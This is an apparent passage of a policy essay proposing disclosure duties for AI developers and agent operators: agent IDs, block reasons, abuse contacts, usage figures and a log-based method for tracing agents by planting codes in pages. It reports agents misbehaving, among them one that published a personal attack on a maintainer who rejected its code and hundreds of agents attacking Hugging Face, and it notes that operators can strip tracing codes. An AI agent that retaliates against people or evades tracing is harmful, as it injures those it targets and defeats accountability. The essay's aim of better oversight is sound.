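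A duty to identify agents will work better if websites also have to justify their blocks, because an agent that identifies itself may be banned, which gives its operator a reason to hide it. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Claude, began editing Wikipedia. Volunteers flagged it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues accept that ban, since hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers.

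Pattison and colleagues say their principles extend to other digital services, and a model sold by monthly subscription is a digital service. When Ana connects OpenClaw to her plan, the developer is the platform and OpenClaw is the agent she has authorised. Saving computing power is a legitimate aim, but a usage limit applied equally to every harness would be less restrictive than a ban on other companies' harnesses. The ban would therefore probably fail the test unless the developer could show that outside harnesses cost more to serve.

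Three papers led by Alan Chan would assign more tasks to the model's developer. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes identifiers attached to an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It assigns these tasks mainly to the "deployer", a term that includes companies that only supply a model for others to build on. OpenAI would therefore have all three tasks for an agent that Farefinch built on GPT.

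OpenAI could do the monitoring and logging, because it sees the prompts and answers. The identifier is harder, because it would reach the railway only if Farefinch passed it on from its harness. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that a deployer in this position "would likely have to work with the customer".

Chan and colleagues describe an ID as a unique code for one running copy of an agent, with links to documentation on the system, past incidents and any agents that this one created. Suppose an agent malfunctions and spams several discussion forums. Each forum reports the same ID to the deployer, which can see that one agent is responsible and shut it down. Without the ID, each forum can only block the agent from its own site. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly with agents that move large sums or contact people, and would still let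 agents without an ID use services.

An agent's ID doesn't have to reveal its operator's name. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's identity and release it only when someone has good grounds to ask. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes national infrastructure in China in which businesses never learn who is behind an agent, but a lawful authority can. This would hide Ana's identity from the railway, but not from the authority.

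Other proposals rely on registration. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would have agents act through a new kind of company that people own and AIs run. A contract would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, so a court could always trace the contract to an owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would link each registered agent to a legal person who is responsible for it and to the documents that define its authority. Both schemes put most of the burden on the owner or operator and would leave the model's developer with little to disclose. Registration might suit an agent that runs a business, but it seems excessive for one that buys Ana a £60 ticket.

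### The duty, item by item

These proposals mostly address the railway's questions. Under them, Farefinch would not learn what access costs, why its key has stopped working or which model answered a request. The table combines both sets of needs.

| Item | Who owes it | Who receives it | When | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access terms, including prices, limits and advantages for the developer's own agent | Developer | The public | At all times; 30 days' notice of changes, except in emergencies | Test accounts; an auditor for the developer's own agent |
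| Restrictions and reasons | Whoever imposes the block | The account holder, and the public if the block covers a whole harness | When the block starts; reply to an appeal within five working days | An auditor reviews a sample of blocks |
| Model served | Developer; resellers and routers pass it on | Agent operator | In every response; notice before a model retires | Signed responses and sampling tests |
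| Identification signals | Operator for its own agent; developer for its own agents and for its instructions to operators | Websites | Before launch and on each visit | Websites check the signatures |
| Abuse contact | Whoever holds the model's logs | Anyone an agent affects | Immediate receipt; complaint forwarded within 24 hours | Test complaints |
| Figures on agent use | Developers and large resellers | The public; more detail for a regulator | Every six months | An auditor recalculates the totals |

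The deadlines are judgement calls. Thirty days is close to the notice Anthropic gave in May 2026, and the 24-hour limit comes from the rules for tracing telephone calls. The identification item would need an exception for journalists and researchers who test how a site treats ordinary visitors.

The table requires signed responses because a model card, the usual document describing a model, is not enough to verify which model is deployed. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that the card provides no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description.

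### What should developers count?

Outsiders know which agents are on sale but very little about how much people use them, or for what. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that summary statistics could show how much agents operate in high-risk settings. Some harms are visible only in such statistics. They give the example of an agent that screens and interviews job applicants and makes the final decision. Each employer might notice nothing odd even if the same bias affected applicants at hundreds of companies.

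The choice of unit matters because a count of requests doesn't show how many tasks agents carried out. Suppose a developer reports 1.2 billion requests in which the model could use a browser. That is 30 million tasks if a typical task takes 40 requests, but 120 million if it takes ten. On an API, the developer can't reliably tell where one task ends and the next begins. It could more easily count the accounts that give the model tools for browsing, making payments, sending messages or running code. That count would miss accounts whose harnesses turn the model's plain text into actions, but the figures would be comparable across reports.

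Developers could break these counts down by access channel and field, such as travel or recruitment. Operators could state their field when they open an account, so nobody has to read their prompts to find out. The report should also give the number of complaints from websites, how many the developer traced to an operator, and how many accounts it restricted and later restored. The public version should leave out very small numbers, because if only three travel companies lost access, even a total could identify Farefinch.

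### An invented developer fills in the form

Tarnbrook is an invented developer that sells its model, Tarn 4, through an API and through a £20 monthly plan that includes Tarnbrook's own agent, Courier. Its entries might look like this:

| Item | API | Monthly plan | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access terms | Any harness that gives its true name; price per token | Outside harnesses allowed through Tarnbrook's login; same weekly limit as Courier | Included in the plan; gets new models two weeks early |
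| Restrictions and reasons | Reason and appeal link in the error message | Same, plus an email to the subscriber | Same abuse checks as outside harnesses |
| Model served | `tarn-4-2027-01-18` in each response; any fallback flagged | Same | Model name on the user's receipt |
| Identification signals | Operators sign under their own domain, with free code from Tarnbrook | Personal agents declare that they are automated, without a personal key | Signs as courier.tarnbrook.example |
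| Abuse contact | Forwards complaints to the operator | Contacts the subscriber and withholds her name | Tarnbrook investigates |
| Figures for six months | 41,000 accounts with agent tools | 310,000 accounts with outside harnesses; 2,000 restricted | 1.9 million users |

Farefinch would learn from the last column that Courier can use each new model two weeks before Farefinch's own agent can. It might still buy from Tarnbrook, but it would know not to plan a big launch for those two weeks.

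### A sudden block on an outside harness

One evening, Tarnbrook finds that thieves are using OpenClaw to resell access to stolen monthly plans. It blocks every plan login that comes through OpenClaw, so Ana's agent stops halfway through changing a booking.

Claude subscribers in a similar position in January 2026 saw their tools fail and had to work out why. Under the duty, Ana's error message would link to a statement of reasons. The statement would tell her that the block covers plan logins through OpenClaw, that Tarnbrook suspects resale but isn't accusing her, and that a person will review the block within three days. It would also tell her that she can finish the booking with an API key, what that would cost, and how to appeal.

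If only customers had a right to reasons for a block, OpenClaw's maintainers would get none, because they have no blocked account. The duty therefore requires a public notice when a block covers a whole harness. Tarnbrook could say in the notice that it had seen single accounts in use from many countries at once, without giving the threshold. The maintainers could then check whether OpenClaw stores its login tokens safely.

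An emergency block on a whole harness could expire after 14 days unless the developer announces it as a change of terms with the usual 30 days' notice. This limit is meant to keep developers from calling every commercial decision an emergency. The developer could still block individual accounts it had evidence against. An auditor could later check whether the thefts were real and whether Tarnbrook had also blocked Courier users with similar traffic.

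The auditor's sample would also make the published figures more useful. Suppose Tarnbrook restricted the accounts of 2,000 subscribers, 300 of them appealed, and Tarnbrook restored 120 accounts. Tarnbrook could truthfully say it had reversed 6% of its restrictions, while a critic could cite the 40% of appeals that succeeded. Neither figure is the error rate, because some of the 1,700 subscribers who didn't appeal may also have been restricted by mistake. If the auditor examines 200 of those cases at random and finds ten mistakes, about 85 of the 1,700 were probably wrong. Adding the 120 successful appeals gives about 205 mistakes, or 10% of all restrictions. With a sample of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 14%, provided Tarnbrook decided the appeals correctly.

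### A website's complaint about an unidentified agent

A visitor to a railway's booking site might start reserving seats and letting the reservations lapse, using Chrome's user-agent string and a rented server's IP address. The railway can block the address, but it doesn't know which developer's abuse contact to write to, because it can't tell whose model the visitor uses, or whether it uses one at all.

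*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tools for detecting and remedying harm from agents as less mature than other agent infrastructure. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to fill part of this gap. Like a confirmation service based on reference numbers, their method relies on a code that the agent passes to its model, but it finds the account behind the agent:

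1. The railway reports the visitor to an authorised body, such as a law enforcement agency or the railway's security provider.
2. That body puts an unusual code, such as "fare note LX-52KD8", on the pages that the visitor receives, and records when the visitor reads them.
3. It sends the code and a narrow time window to the likely developers.
4. Each developer searches its logs for prompts that contain the code within that window, and finds the account that sent them.

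Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with codes like this when the operator isn't trying to avoid it. The method works only if the developer keeps logs and either the agent is still active or the website already prints a different reference on each page.

Suppose Tarnbrook finds the code in Farefinch's prompts. Farefinch had forgotten to install the signing software when it moved its agent to a new server. A bug also made the agent reserve another seat whenever a page loaded slowly. Tarnbrook forwards the complaint, and Farefinch fixes the bug that morning.

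| Party | What it learns now | What it would also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, after the block | Her agent has stopped | The reason, the scope, how to continue and how to appeal |
| OpenClaw's maintainers | Users are reporting errors | The kind of traffic that led to the block and the review date |
| The railway | An address and a browser name | Which company runs the agent, and what it has fixed |
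| Farefinch | Perhaps that the railway has blocked its server | Which requests caused trouble, and when |
| Tarnbrook | Nothing about the reservations | That a customer's agent is disrupting a website |

Tarnbrook can give the railway Farefinch's name if Tarnbrook's terms require business customers to agree to such disclosures. The railway would need a court order to get the name of a private person who runs her own agent.

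A match in the logs is not conclusive, because somebody might have stolen Farefinch's key. Tarnbrook should therefore ask Farefinch for an explanation before closing the account. The method could also expose innocent people. For example, a stalker could plant a code in a message to find out who runs an anonymous account. This is why Chocron and colleagues let only authorised bodies make requests.

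The contact should also cover agents that a developer runs for its own tests. About 700 agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to a METR investigation that Davis Wright Tremaine describes. Chocron and colleagues note that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations converged.

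### Who should the duty cover, and who should check it?

A threshold based on training compute, like the one in SB 53, would be a poor fit because many agents may run on a model that falls below it. Even a small developer can afford to publish its terms, name the model in each response and answer complaints. Audits and six-monthly figures cost more, so they could apply only to developers with, say, more than 1,000 business customers that run agents.

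An operator's duties should depend more on what its agent does than on the company's size. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that rules might cover only businesses above a certain size, and that business uses matter more than personal ones. That approach is sensible for record-keeping, but a bug at a six-person company can reserve every seat on a train, so a small company's agent should still identify itself when it makes purchases or reservations.

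Signing requests and publishing a contact address shouldn't cost Farefinch much, since free code exists. Farefinch should also give each of its agents a separate API key. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, which make it harder to tell which agent caused a problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends a persistent ID for each running copy and a log of everything it does. A bank might need that, but Farefinch could start by logging purchases and reservations.

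The larger risk for small operators is that websites will accept only agents from a few well-known companies. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service for agent identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which helped spread encrypted web connections by giving websites free certificates. They also suggest that when something goes wrong, courts and regulators could be more lenient with operators who follow the rules.

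The law could prescribe exact fields or state only a general principle, such as a duty to give builders the information they need. The AI Agent Index is a good argument for fixed fields, because Staufer and colleagues filled in the same fields for every agent and so could count the gaps. They found no information for 227 of 1,350 entries. They also distinguished between "none found", "none" and "not applicable". A developer's form could offer "none", "not applicable" and "withheld, with reasons", so that an empty box would always be a breach. But fixed fields go out of date, and the Index's own fields changed substantially between its 2024 and 2025 editions. Lawmakers could let a regulator update the form each year, and add a general duty to report any other change that would affect a builder's decisions.

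Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Even a well-meaning developer can let its documents become outdated. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the original system card.

Audits can fail too. TRUSTe sold privacy certificates to websites but often skipped checks it claimed to make. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues cite evidence that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others, presumably because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor itself and publishing the auditor's methods. It could also run some checks directly, such as sending each developer ten test complaints a year and timing the replies.

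Companies may report their mistakes more openly if the reports stay confidential, as has happened in aviation. But confidentiality is a poor reason to keep a website's operator, such as a railway, from learning what happened on its own site. A developer could send the regulator a full account of each serious fault, tell the operators of affected websites what they need to know, and publish only the number of such faults.

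### What would the duty miss?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the company that trained it then has no customer account to trace, no logs to search and no access key to withdraw. Another company that hosts the model for paying customers can name the model, accept complaints and search its own logs. Chocron and colleagues' method covers these hosts, but not people who run a model on their own machines.

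Chan and colleagues consider asking cloud companies to look for large groups of agents on rented hardware and check that the agents' operators have identification and monitoring in place. They also warn that because a few companies dominate that market, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Surveillance on that scale would be disproportionate if the aim were to trace abandoned seat reservations.

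Resellers make agents harder to trace. If Farefinch buys Claude through Bedrock, AWS usually holds the logs, so AWS would have to run the search. An undocumented reseller may put thousands of customers through one account. Tarnbrook could trace the railway's complaint only to that account, and its main sanction would be to close it. Tarnbrook could require resellers to forward complaints and keep a separate code for each customer, but dishonest resellers would probably ignore this.

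Agents that combine several models are harder still to trace. Suppose Farefinch uses another company's small model to read and summarise the railway's pages, and Tarn 4 to choose what to click. The railway's code might appear only in the other company's logs. Tarnbrook would search its own logs and truthfully report no match, although its model had chosen every click. Only Farefinch would have the complete record, so it should log which model handled each step. If the agent also hands tasks to other companies' agents, each handover should narrow what the next agent may do. However, Otsuka and colleagues find that no deployed standard can verify a chain of several handovers.

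A local agent can still be traced if it uses a hosted model, because its prompts pass through the host's servers. If both the agent and the model run on Ana's laptop, no company sees the activity. Chan and colleagues suggest that reports from the people and websites the agent deals with could help provide the missing information, but someone would still have to identify the laptop's owner.

Some operators will ignore the rules. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, describes how an agent wrote and published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. He didn't know who owned the agent, but he said in a later post that the operator had come forward. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports his view that ChatGPT or Claude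 would have refused to write the attack, but that this OpenClaw agent had no such safeguards. If the agent used a hosted model, Shambaugh could have asked an authorised body to plant a code in his next reply. An abuse contact alone would have helped only if he had guessed the right developer.

A determined operator can strip unusual codes from a page before it reaches the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals that an agent can't discard as easily, such as a particular combination of a page's subject, layout and style. If the operator's software removes or replaces those features, the agent loses information it needs for the task. In their experiments, these signals withstood attempts at evasion.

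Malicious operators also have reason to keep using hosted models, which are convenient and include the most capable ones. Chocron and colleagues point to a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to spy on roughly thirty targets. But an operator who settles for an open model on his own hardware can avoid every item in the table. The railway would then have to limit the damage with measures that don't depend on identifying him, such as taking a deposit for each reserved seat.
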